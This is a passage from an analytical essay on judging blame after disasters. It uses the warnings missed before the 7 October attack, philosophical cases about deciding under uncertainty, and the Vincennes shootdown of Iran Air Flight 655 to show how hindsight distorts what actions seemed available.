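False alarms were a particular problem on the last night before the attack. Between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack, Hamas gradually activated 45 Israeli SIM cards in its fighters' phones. Agents of Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, dismissed this because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the year before, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), a report on the service's own inquiry.

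The agents were right to ask how often the sign had appeared without an attack, but one earlier occasion is a poor basis for an answer. That occasion may not have been a false alarm. Ynet reports that Hamas first planned its invasion for the Jewish High Holidays of 2022, which fell at that time of year, and then postponed it. If the phones were part of those preparations, the precedent that reassured the agents in 2023 was a sign of the postponed attack.

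Army investigators counted five warning signs that night, including the SIM cards and suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how officers explained each one, mainly by saying similar things had happened before. There were also reassuring signs. The border was so quiet on 6 October that one duty officer had nothing to put in his daily report.

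Explaining the signs one at a time can be a serious mistake. Suppose that each sign had the same error rates as the pattern in the table, and that the signs were independent. The chance of attack would be 4% given any one of them, but more than 99% given all five. If a single cause, such as an exercise, always produced all five at once, the chance given all five would still be only 4%. The officers did have one explanation for all five signs. Leaks from a cabinet meeting had suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders, which would have given Hamas a reason to prepare. To test this explanation, an investigator would have to count the quiet nights on which all five signs had appeared together.

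Few of the people deciding that night had all the information. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, took part in the consultations but learned of Jericho Wall only after the war had begun. The head of the Operations Division had not heard of it either, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*. The air force passed on its own reports of irregular activity in Gaza, but Israel Hayom's *How the Israeli Air Force caught completely off guard by Hamas* (2025) says that military intelligence did not tell it about the SIM cards. Someone who knew of the plan had much more reason to worry about the SIM cards.

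Halevi and the head of Southern Command decided not to raise the alert for the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division. Barnea argues that they considered only how probable an attack was and should have given more weight to how bad it would be. This is sound advice when a disaster is unlikely but precautions against it are easy to take. But he also mentions the argument that the army underestimated the damage an attack could do. If so, the officers might have weighed both factors and still decided not to raise the alert.

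### What the Israeli inquiries have found

The army's investigators concluded in February 2025 that there had been "no negligence that night" but "a rigid mindset". They thought a single authority with the full picture would probably have issued an alert. In November 2025 a committee under another retired general, Sami Turgeman, reviewed 25 of the army's investigations and went further. Israel National News reports that the committee found professional analysis of the intelligence the army had could have led to an alert and a significant response, and that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence.

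These findings favour Wohlstetter's critics, but much more strongly for the years before the attack than for the night before it. Jericho Wall showed how and where Hamas might attack, but not when. Officers needed to know the timing to decide whether to wake the border garrison, but not to decide how many troops to keep there all year. For the decision about troop numbers, they had over a year to study the detailed plan. In 2022 the army's Operations Directorate held only two discussions about it and took no additional measures.

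Turgeman's committee thought the army had not adequately investigated its handling of Jericho Wall, and Numa's panel took up that task. In July 2026 Numa said he was still trying to establish why the army had failed for nearly a decade to understand plans "placed at our doorstep". Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) adds that he was shocked that some officers had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists.

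The dispute has also reached the courts. Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, fought his dismissal with documents that became public in October 2026. Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026) reports that he denies brushing aside the sergeant from Unit 8200 who had warned about Hamas's exercises. He says that she looked for the exercises on his instructions, and he produced an email telling her that he wanted to raise the assessment of the threat. However, he did not invite her to the discussion he arranged, and he acknowledges scheduling it for after the holidays. The court rejected his petition. The email, which he wrote before the attack, supports his account, but the delay suggests that he did not consider the matter urgent.

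Halevi later called the attack a preventable failure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief*. He may well be right, but that doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the attack, since more troops on the border could have prevented it either way. He also called for a state commission of inquiry, which Israel still had not set up by the third anniversary. Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that critics fear further delay will lead to lost evidence and confused testimony.

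### When was a warning readable?

The best evidence that people could have read a warning correctly is a document from before the event in which someone read it correctly and gave reasons that did not depend on luck. V's message meets this standard better than anything the Hawaiian commanders had, because the sergeant's colleagues could compare Hamas's exercises with a captured plan. Kimmel and Short had no captured Japanese plan, only American warnings that a surprise air attack on Pearl Harbor was possible, including an estimate their own air commanders wrote in March 1941.

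An investigator should then work out which decisions the warning could have justified. Siman-Tov's reports concerned an assault that might begin within days, so they were directly relevant to whether to mobilise. V's message was a reason to strengthen the border, but Halevi could not have learned from it that the attack would come on the morning of 7 October.

An investigator also needs the files from quiet periods, including any earlier warnings that came to nothing from the person who warned of the disaster. The Japanese order to report the position of ships in Pearl Harbor is strong evidence of a planned attack there only if Japan seldom asked the same about ports it did not attack. The investigator can then give analysts everything the officers received in the week before the attack and in several ordinary weeks, without telling them the dates. If the analysts pick out the week before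 the attack no more often than they would by chance, the warnings did not show when the attack was coming.

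## When was the correct action available to the person who had to act?

Even a clear warning is useful only to someone who can act on it. After a disaster, critics often name something that would have prevented it, such as holding fire or refusing a prisoner's pass, and then argue like this:

1. Action A would have prevented the disaster.
2. So A was available to the person in charge.
3. So that person was at fault for not doing A.

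Investigators can often show that Statement 1, a counterfactual, is true, but the other two statements do not follow from it. An *available action* is one that the person could carry out in time and had sufficient reason to choose, given the information within reach at the time. To show that A was available, a critic must also show that the person had time to do A, could have thought of it, had the authority to do it, and had evidence that favoured it over the alternatives.

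To fault someone for not taking an available action, a critic also has to show that what the person did instead was unreasonable, because a person can have good reasons for more than one choice. In Baron and Hershey's experiment, for example, the man offered $200 or a gamble could sensibly have taken either.

### Where the search for causes stops

Critics seldom spell out these premises, because the person nearest the accident obviously had other options. Woods and Cook observe in *Perspectives on Human Error* that people looking for causes usually stop once they find someone near the accident who "could have acted differently" and so prevented it.

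In 1947, investigators blamed pilots for a series of military air crashes after noticing that the aircraft could be flown, that other pilots flew them safely, and that the cockpit contained the data the pilot needed. The researchers Fitts and Jones then studied how pilots used their cockpits. They found that pilots quite often misread instruments or operated the wrong control, especially when busy, and that the design of the displays and controls made these mistakes predictable. Pilots often caught such mistakes before they did any harm.

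The investigators were right that a pilot who crashed could have used the correct control. But in almost every accident, someone involved could have acted differently, so identifying that person explains very little. Dismissing the pilot would also have left the same controls in place for the next one.

### Time, imagination and authority

A critic who knows the outcome tends to count the time available from the first sign of danger. The person who had to act had only the time between first having a reason to act and the last moment when acting would have helped, and he needed some of it to decide and pass on orders. At Pearl Harbor, General Short's fighters were on four hours' notice, so ordering them into the air was a poor response to any warning that arrived an hour before the attack, though he could have kept them at higher readiness beforehand.

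People also often underestimate how many options a person has to search through. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, imagines a doctor who tries to list every treatment she could prescribe. He found a website listing at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States. Pairs of drugs alone would give her about 288 million more options. A real doctor considers the few treatments that her training and experience bring to mind, while a critic who knows how the patient died has to find only one that would have saved him.

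A critic needs to show more than that the person knew the relevant fact. Education researchers call knowledge *inert* if people can produce it in an exam but do not think of it when they need it elsewhere. Woods and Cook say reviewers overlook this and assume that anyone who has shown some knowledge in one setting will have it in mind in every other. Better evidence would be that the person had practised the action in a drill, or that colleagues with the same training had thought of it in similar situations.

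Authority can be hard to judge because people without it can often ask someone who has it. Short had no command over the navy's patrol aircraft, so he could not have sent them out, but he could have asked Kimmel what they were doing. A critic who faults Short for not asking, rather than for not sending patrols, has to show that the question would have led Kimmel to send them in the right direction, even though Kimmel had too few aircraft to cover every direction for long.

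### The locked safe

The premise about evidence causes the most trouble. Suppose a man needs medicine from a locked safe but does not know its three-digit combination, which is 417. He is physically able to dial 417, it would take him ten seconds, and nobody forbids it. Yet it would be absurd to blame him for not dialing it.

The man faces 1,000 *indistinguishable situations*, meaning states of the world that fit everything he can observe, one for each combination the safe might have. A different number opens the safe in each situation, so no single number works in all of them. The critic has shown that an action works in the actual situation. To blame the man, the critic must show that an action was the best choice across all 1,000 situations.

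Logicians who study action under imperfect information call a strategy *uniform* if it prescribes the same choice in all the situations that a person cannot tell apart. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) describes a traveller at a fork in the road. A sign tells her that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. She knows that she can reach prosperity, but not how. If the left-hand road led to prosperity in both of the situations she cannot tell apart, she would know how, because she could turn left without learning which situation she was in.

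The man with the safe has a uniform strategy too if he has enough time, because he can try every number from 000 to 999, which takes at most two hours and 47 minutes at ten seconds each. If he needs the medicine within ten minutes, he can try only 60 numbers and has a 6% chance of success. Whether he can open the safe depends on his knowledge and his time together, and a critic who checks each separately may miss this.

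*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) distinguishes "subjective" ability, which requires a strategy that succeeds from every state people consider possible, from "objective" ability, which requires one that succeeds from the actual state. It also has a symbol for what people might achieve "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way". Anyone who says that the man could have dialled 417 is assuming a lucky guess.

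*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) applies this idea to blame. In its example, a self-driving truck's brakes fail as it approaches an intersection. The driver of an approaching car can avoid a collision by slowing down if the truck is going fast, or by speeding up if it is going slowly, but she cannot judge the truck's speed. She slows down and the vehicles collide.

By their definition, a person is to blame for an outcome only if it happened and she had an action that would have prevented it in every initial situation she could not tell apart from the real one. The driver had no such action, so she is not to blame. A self-driving car that had received the truck's exact speed by radio would be to blame for the same collision, because it could have calculated that speeding up would avoid it.

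### When the best choice is certain to be second best

People often have a cautious option that they know is not the best one. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) discusses a well-known example by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill has no way to tell which is which.

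Jill should clearly prescribe drug A, even if B happens to be the cure. *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith 2011) gives figures from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's version of the case, in which a complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40 and death −100. At even odds, B and C are each worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25 on average, compared with 40 for A. On these values, Jill would need to be more than 93% sure that B was the cure to have good reason to prescribe it.

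A case about trapped miners has the same structure. *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988) used an early version, and *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) gives the usual one. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, the rescuers don't know which, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which sends all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and the miner lowest down drowns.

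| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers should block neither shaft unless they are more than 90% sure where the miners are. Suppose they block neither, one man drowns, and an inquiry finds that all ten were in shaft A. His family can truthfully say that blocking shaft A would have saved him. The rescuers knew beforehand that blocking one of the shafts would save everyone, but they had no good reason to block either because they weren't sure enough which one it was.

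### Two meanings of "ought"

Philosophers often separate two senses of "ought" in such cases. In Parfit's terms, an act is *objectively* right if the person ought to do it given all the morally relevant facts, and *subjectively* right if the person ought to do it given what they have reason to believe. Blocking neither shaft is subjectively right, although certain to be objectively wrong. Parfit ties blame to the subjective sense. He mentions that critics mock utilitarians for holding that Hitler's parents acted wrongly in having a child. The claim sounds absurd only if it implies blame, and it does not, since the parents could not have known what their child would do.

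Both senses are useful to an inquiry. In Mason's example, Jill later discovers that a patient's blood type determines which drug is the cure. Jill might then say that drug B would have been the right one, because she wants to do better next time. John might say that she was right to give him the safe drug, because he is judging her as a doctor. An inquiry could recommend testing blood types in future and still find no fault with Jill. Problems arise when the inquiry writes that she "should have prescribed B" as a lesson for other doctors and newspapers read this as an accusation.

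The miners case also shows how the confusion can look like sound logic. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block A. The miners are in shaft A, so the rescuers ought to block A. Both premises sound true, yet the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. The common explanation is that "ought" is objective in the argument and subjective in the verdict on the rescuers. Kolodny and MacFarlane reject this explanation and conclude, more radically, that inferring Q from "if P, then Q" and P is not always valid. On either explanation, the critic cannot use this argument to show that the rescuers chose badly on the evidence they had.

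Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the two senses of "ought" make it hard to explain advice. Suppose someone who knows where the miners are tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A". He seems to disagree with their plan, but if they mean the subjective "ought" and he means the objective one, their claims don't conflict. This is a difficulty for the theory, but it does not help the critic. Blocking shaft A becomes available to the rescuers if the adviser speaks before the flood and they have reason to trust him, but it was never available to them if he first speaks at the inquiry.

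Some philosophers maintain that people ought to do whatever would in fact be best. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, objects that "ought" implies "can", and that people cannot produce the best consequences available to them. According to Andrić, her example is an amateur who must beat the chess champion Karpov to bring about the best result. Some series of legal moves might well beat him, and the amateur is physically able to make each of them, but few people would say that the amateur can beat Karpov.

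Erik Carlson, replying in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* (1999), doubted that people typically lack this ability. Andrić also thinks the objective view is compatible with "ought" implying "can". An inquiry into blame does not have to settle the dispute, because even if Jill's prescription was objectively wrong, that alone is no reason to blame her.

### An unidentified aircraft

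The same reasoning applies to a warship. In an invented case, an approaching aircraft is either an attacker or an airliner, and the crew can fire or hold fire. If it is an attacker, holding fire leads to 100 expected deaths. If it is an airliner, firing kills 290 people, the number who died when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The other two combinations cause no deaths, not counting the attacker's own crew.

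If *p* is the chance that the aircraft is an attacker, holding fire results in 100*p* expected deaths and firing results in 290(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* = 290/390, or about 74%.

| Chance of an attack | Expected deaths if the crew fires | Expected deaths if the crew holds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 145 | 50 |
| 70% | 87 | 70 |
| 75% | 72.5 | 75 |
| 80% | 58 | 80 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 95 |

If the evidence supports an 80% chance of an attack, firing is the better choice, but one time in five the aircraft will be an airliner. In that case, holding fire would have saved everyone, and an inquiry will easily prove it. But the crew didn't have sufficient reason to hold fire, so on these figures that action was not available to them. At 50%, holding fire is clearly better, and a crew that fires has decided badly even if the aircraft turns out to be an attacker.

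A modest hindsight bias can reverse the verdict, as with the heart operation. If knowing that the aircraft was an airliner lowers a reviewer's estimate of the chance of an attack from 80% to 70%, he will conclude that the crew should have held fire. At about 75%, the choice between firing and holding fire is so close that competent officers could reasonably disagree, and a reviewer should hesitate to call either one a fault.

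The calculation also counts all deaths equally. If a navy considers it twice as bad to kill a civilian as to lose a sailor, the break-even point rises to about 85%, and the crew should hold fire at 80%. Woods and Cook warn that reviewers know which goal turned out to matter most and assume it should have been obvious at the time. Protecting airliners looks like the obvious priority after a crew has shot one down, just as protecting the ship does after a missile has hit it. A fair reviewer would judge the crew by the priorities in its orders, and criticise the orders separately if they were wrong.

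A definition of blame that requires certainty works poorly here. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, the crew would be to blame for the passengers' deaths even if an attack had been 99% likely, because holding fire was certain to prevent those deaths. But if the outcome is described as "some people die", the crew would not be to blame even if an attack had been only 1% likely, because neither choice was certain to prevent every death.

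*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) avoids this by making blame a matter of degree. How much an action is to blame for an outcome depends on how far another action would have lowered the chance of that outcome, and on what would have been lost by taking that other action. For example, Bob is not particularly blameworthy for Tom's death if he could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. At an 80% chance of an attack, holding fire would have lowered the chance of killing the passengers from 20% to zero, but it would also have led to an expected 80 deaths among the crew, which greatly reduces the blame for firing.

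A real crew would seldom have a figure such as 80%. Smith describes a physician, Harry, who must choose whether to treat a patient's tremor. If he does nothing, the worst result is that she loses the use of a foot, while either of the two treatments could leave her without the use of a hand. Harry doesn't know the probabilities. A reliable colleague tells him that one of the treatments has the highest expected value, but not which one. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, because he would not risk the patient's hand.

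Choosing the option with the least bad worst case may therefore be sensible for someone who knows almost nothing about the odds. Under this rule, the warship's crew would always have to hold fire, however strong the signs of an attack, because the worst case is 290 deaths if they fire and 100 if they don't. A reviewer who thinks they should have followed the rule needs to show that they knew almost nothing about the odds.

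### When ignorance is a fault

A person may be to blame for having so little information. Parfit defines subjective rightness by what a person has reason to believe, because unreasonable beliefs "cannot justify his acts". Mason judges an act by what a reasonable person would have believed in the circumstances, without requiring exceptional powers of reasoning. The law often does the same. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018) notes that the US Model Penal Code grades responsibility by what someone "knew or should have known". At Nuremberg, the judges did not accept Walter Kuntze's ignorance of what was in his own reports as an excuse.

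Holly Smith analysed this problem in an earlier paper, *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). One of her examples is a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes, because he has not read a recent journal article about the danger. He does what he thinks best when he treats the baby, and his fault lies in his earlier decision not to read the journal. As in other cases of moral luck, it is less clear whether the injury makes him more blameworthy than a colleague who also ignored the journal but never had to treat such a baby.

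To show that someone was to blame for not knowing something, a critic has to show that they could have found out. Suppose the warship's crew can make a check that identifies the aircraft with certainty, but the delay gives an attacker a 30% chance of striking before the crew can fire. At an 80% chance of an attack, checking leads to 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24 expected deaths, compared with 58 for firing at once. A crew that fires without checking has made a serious mistake, even though firing was better than simply holding fire. But if the delay gave an attacker a 90% chance of striking first, checking would lead to 72 expected deaths, and the crew would be right to fire at once.

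The critic also needs to know what the check would have revealed. An officer who ignores a report is careless whatever it contains, but his carelessness did not cause the disaster if the report contained nothing useful. And the critic must not choose the check in hindsight. A crew has time for only a few of the many checks it could make, so the critic must show that the crew had reason to choose the one that would have identified this aircraft over the others.

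### When an earlier choice removed the option

A person may also have limited his own options earlier, as Roberto Felix did when he jumped onto a moving car. Suppose the warship's captain has sailed so close to a hostile coast that he no longer has time for the check. At an 80% chance of an attack, he is right to fire. An officer who had replaced him a minute earlier would also be right to fire, and nobody would blame that officer for the ship's position. Criticism of the captain should therefore address his decision to sail there.

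The captain's decision to sail close to the coast needs its own calculation, based on what he knew at the time. Losing the chance to check raises the expected deaths in such an encounter from 24 to 58, an increase of 34. If he had reason to expect an encounter like this on one voyage in a hundred, sailing close to the coast added about 0.34 expected deaths. Rescuing several sailors from the water would probably justify that risk. A critic who starts from the shootdown and counts all 34 expected deaths treats a rare encounter as certain.

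### When someone else could have prevented it

An action can also be unavailable to someone who lacks information that another person has. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) discusses the murder of Tatiana Tarasoff in California in October 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, had told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's clinic, that he intended to buy a gun and kill her. Moore reported this to the campus police. Tarasoff's parents could have taken her on a long holiday that October, but they did not know she would be in danger.

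The parents could therefore have saved her but didn't know which action to choose, while the university had knowledge that they needed. Naumov and Tao define a second kind of blame for this situation, which applies to people who knew how *someone else* could have prevented the outcome. They count only what people knew beforehand. Their model treats the university rather harshly, because it assumes the university knew for certain which month was dangerous, when it could at most have estimated this. But a warning takes so little effort that even a rough estimate might have justified one.

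In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient, which may mean warning the victim or the police. The duty applies if the therapist recognises the danger, or should have recognised it by the standards of the profession.

In military and technical accidents, the person with more knowledge is often a designer or a commander. The psychologist James Reason, quoted by Woods and Cook, wrote that operators "tend to be the inheritors of system defects". A commander can also foresee things an operator cannot. Suppose he orders crews to fire whenever the chance of an attack is above 74%, and they meet ten aircraft, each 80% likely to be an attacker. Each crew can reasonably believe that its own target is hostile. But the commander should expect them to shoot down about two airliners, and the chance that they shoot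 down at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

He cannot then claim that nobody could have foreseen such an accident. He also has months to reduce the risk, while each crew has only minutes. If he can give the crews time and equipment for the check described above, he saves an average of 34 lives per encounter, or 340 over the ten. That action may well have been available to him even though no crew could have taken it.

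Blaming commanders and designers can involve the same mistake as blaming operators. A designer has a limited budget and thousands of possible defects to consider. A critic who knows which dial the pilot misread can easily find the person who could have drawn it differently, but the critic also needs evidence that the designer had reason before the crash to work on that dial. Such evidence existed for the cockpits that Fitts and Jones studied. Pilots had often made the same mistakes and landed safely, so a manufacturer could have learned about the problem by asking them.

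## Could the crew of the Vincennes have recognised the airliner in time?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty investigated over the next few weeks, and his report appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), with comments by General George Crist, who ordered the investigation, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Radar recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system show the airliner climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it. Yet shortly before the captain fired, crewmen reported that it was descending. The obvious conclusion is that they should have read the altitude properly.

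### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships, and American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. That morning the Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats, one of which had shot at its helicopter. The ship opened fire on them four minutes before the airliner took off. Its captain, Will Rogers, had received warnings of a possible Iranian attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had also just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with airlines. During a battle in April, fighters from there had threatened American ships.

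The table follows the aircraft from take-off, with distances in nautical miles.

| Minutes after take-off | What the crew saw or heard | What investigators established later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Radar found an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, 47 miles away | It was Flight 655, leaving 27 minutes late |
| 1 | A crewman checked the airline schedule and found no match | The schedule listed the flight at its earlier time |
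| 3 | An operator picked up a code that Iranian F-14s used | The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground |
| 4 | Rogers told headquarters he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away; an officer called out that it might be an airliner | The officer was right |
| 5 | The aircraft reached 20 miles without answering; Rogers held fire | The pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency |
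| 6 | Crewmen reported that it was descending | It was climbing past 11,000 feet |
| 7 | Rogers fired two missiles | They hit it at 13,500 feet, eight miles away |

Rogers first heard that the aircraft might be a threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and the speedboats took much of his attention. One of the ship's two guns jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information center.

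The crew could not have known that the pilot was not listening, but they could have found out the airliner's correct altitude in time, because their own consoles displayed it.

The false F-14 report came from IFF (identification friend or foe), the electronic system military forces use to recognise their own aircraft. A ship sends out a coded signal, and equipment on the aircraft replies. Only military aircraft reply in Mode II, while both military and civil aircraft use Mode III. Fogarty thought the operator had selected the airliner as it left the airport and not adjusted his equipment as it flew on. For almost 90 seconds the operator was still sending signals to the area around Bandar Abbas, where a parked military aircraft could have answered. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day carried signals further than normal.

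Another crewman repeated the check and got only a Mode III reply. This was a reason to doubt that the aircraft was an F-14, but it did not rule one out, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent Mode III and followed airline routes, and the fighters that threatened American ships in April had sent no code.

### How strong was the evidence of an attack?

Much of what made the aircraft look hostile would have looked the same even if the crew had known that airliners were nearby. Crowe stressed that it had come from a military airfield and was heading straight for the ship. But airlines had scheduled ten flights from that airfield, Bandar Abbas, that day. The gunfight had also brought the Vincennes to within about a mile of the centre of the airway to Dubai, so any airliner on that route would have seemed to be heading for the ship.

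The pilot's silence was also weaker evidence than it seemed. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history written for the US Navy, reports that the ship sent seven warnings on a military distress frequency and three on the civil one, but none on air traffic control frequencies. Some addressed an "unknown aircraft" at a given course and speed, and others an "Iranian F-14". Fogarty found such wording ambiguous and thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to listen to the distress frequency. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. In June a British Airways flight had nearly collided with another airliner after turning as an American warship directed.

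Rogers had some reason to think that a challenged aircraft was probably military. Over the previous month, American ships in the region had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been on 2 February, so none of those 125 challenges seems to have been followed by an attack. On an ordinary day, then, even correctly identifying an aircraft as an F-14 would have been weak evidence that it was going to attack. The fight with the speedboats made an attack more likely, but the crew had only one close precedent for that situation, the battle in April.

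### Why did five people report a descent?

*Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) examines why investigators disagreed about the airliner's altitude. Five people at separate consoles described the plane as descending, although the recordings show that it never did.

Five witnesses who influenced each other are not much better than one. If each crewman had a 5% chance of mistaking a climb for a descent, five working independently would all make that mistake about once in three million times. If four of them followed the first, all five would be wrong once in 20. Crowe noted that it was unclear whether the men had reached their conclusions independently. They were all using crowded voice circuits, so one man's mistake could easily have spread.

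Fogarty's main explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort what they see to fit a story they already believe. He applied it mainly to the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on data about aircraft. The petty officer was convinced an F-14 was approaching and thought the officer coordinating air defence was weak and inexperienced. Whenever the circuit was free, he reminded his superiors of the threat, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

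Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator may have made a simpler mistake, either reading out only distances, which others took for altitudes, or swapping the two figures. Reports of an aircraft's distance falling from 11 miles to 10 and then 9 could sound like a descent from 11,000 feet.

Some of the crew's memories may have been of events after the missiles hit. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at six miles. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet as it fell into the sea, but that was 33 seconds after the first missile struck. This could explain why he remembered the figure, but not the reports of a descent before Rogers fired.

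Rogers rejected scenario fulfillment. In his memoir, which Roberts quotes, he reports that a navy medical team found it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people had all misperceived the data in the same way after looking at their displays long enough to take in what they saw. This objection is strong if each man misread his own display, but weaker if some of them repeated what they had heard.

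Fogarty, however, said that navy medical experts had supported his explanation. Roberts treats these experts as the team that Rogers quotes, but they may have been different people. Fogarty consulted a psychiatrist and a physiologist before he finished his report on 28 July, while Roberts describes a psychiatrist and a psychologist who left the ship on 7 August.

The third explanation is that the crew were looking at the wrong aircraft. In her master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) compared the crew's recollections statistically with the recorded data and concluded that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought. She argued that Aegis had swapped the airliner's track number, the label the crew used for it, with that of an American A-6 attack aircraft.

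Cox gives one account of how Rogers could have thought the airliner was descending. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, while the nearby frigate Sides labelled it 4131. The computer matched the two labels to the same aircraft, kept 4131 and reassigned 4474 to a navy jet descending towards a carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, someone correctly told him that this aircraft, now the jet, was descending at 450 knots.

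Fogarty's timeline gives this theory some support. About two minutes before the ship fired its missiles, the timeline shows an aircraft labelled 4474 flying at 448 knots. The crew remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots, but its actual speed was about 380. However, aircraft 4474 was 110 miles away, so anyone who read its full details should have noticed that it was not the one approaching the ship. It also disappeared from the system 40 seconds later, apparently before the coordinator began reporting a descent at around 15 miles. The crew's recollections of when they heard the reports vary, so the timing does not rule out the theory.

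### How a guess became a finding

Roberts is mainly concerned with how guesses come to be treated as facts, and she does not choose between these explanations. Fogarty wrote only that stress and distorted perception "may have played a major role", but in October 1988 five psychologists, including Fischhoff, told Congress that both had clearly contributed. Congress then funded a research programme on decisions under stress, and its studies used the Vincennes as an example.

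The same thing later happened to the rival explanation, the swapped number. *The Vicennes incident*, an article written more than five years after the shootdown, said that many questions remained open and might never be fully answered, but in 2018 Cox told the swapped-number story as fact.

Roberts gives several reasons why combat decisions are hard to reconstruct. Governments want answers quickly, and Fogarty finished his report 25 days after the shootdown. Investigators have to combine technical recordings with the memories of many people, often with the help of experts thousands of miles away. They usually arrange the evidence in a timeline, which shows the order of events but not what caused them. Fogarty's team also reportedly failed to interview some important witnesses, including commanders on the carrier Forrestal, which Dotterway thought the A-6 had come from.

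Even the first official account had major errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe originally said that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor, when it was actually climbing inside the corridor.

### Would the right altitude have saved the airliner?

In his comments on Fogarty's report, Crowe argued that a correct altitude would probably not have changed the outcome. He thought one more piece of information would not have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship from nine miles away. Roberts wrongly attributes this argument to Fogarty, who considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile. Fogarty also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his own combat system. Crist thought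 the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

The disagreement depends partly on how sure Rogers already was of an attack. Suppose an attacking fighter is a third as likely as an airliner to be climbing steadily at that distance. If Rogers thought an attack 80% likely, learning of the climb should have lowered his estimate to 57%, below the 74% at which firing became the better choice in the invented warship case above. If he thought an attack 95% likely, his estimate should have fallen only to 86%, and he would still have fired.

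Nobody recorded the captain's estimate, but he had planned to fire at 20 miles and then waited, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. So he was not yet certain when the false reports of a descent began, 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. This makes Crist's view more plausible than Crowe's, but it doesn't prove that the correct altitude would have changed the captain's mind.

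The officer who advised Rogers on air defence could have checked the aircraft's altitude. According to Crist, he only had to glance at the console in front of him. At 380 knots, the aircraft would have come about half a mile closer during a five-second check. He also had a reason to choose this check over others, because earlier reports had correctly described a climb and the new ones contradicted them just as Rogers was about to fire.

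Crist gave the officer a letter of censure for failing to check the reports. Crowe agreed that the officer should have confirmed such reports, but had the letter withdrawn. He argued that nobody in a battle can check every piece of data, and that a letter meant as private advice made little sense after so much publicity.

### What the Stark seemed to teach

Rogers also knew the danger of waiting. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter had fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The formal investigation, released by the Department of the Navy (2018), shows that the captain, Glenn Brindel, was in his cabin during the last minutes, and that the tactical action officer on watch assumed the aircraft would fly harmlessly past. When an operator asked to warn the aircraft by radio six minutes before the first missile hit, the officer replied, "No, wait".

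Given what was known at the time, the officer had good reason to expect no attack. The U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, Proceedings, reported that Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, but had never attacked an American warship. Iraq was practically an ally. If American ships had fired at every Iraqi fighter that came close, they would have shot down many friendly aircraft.

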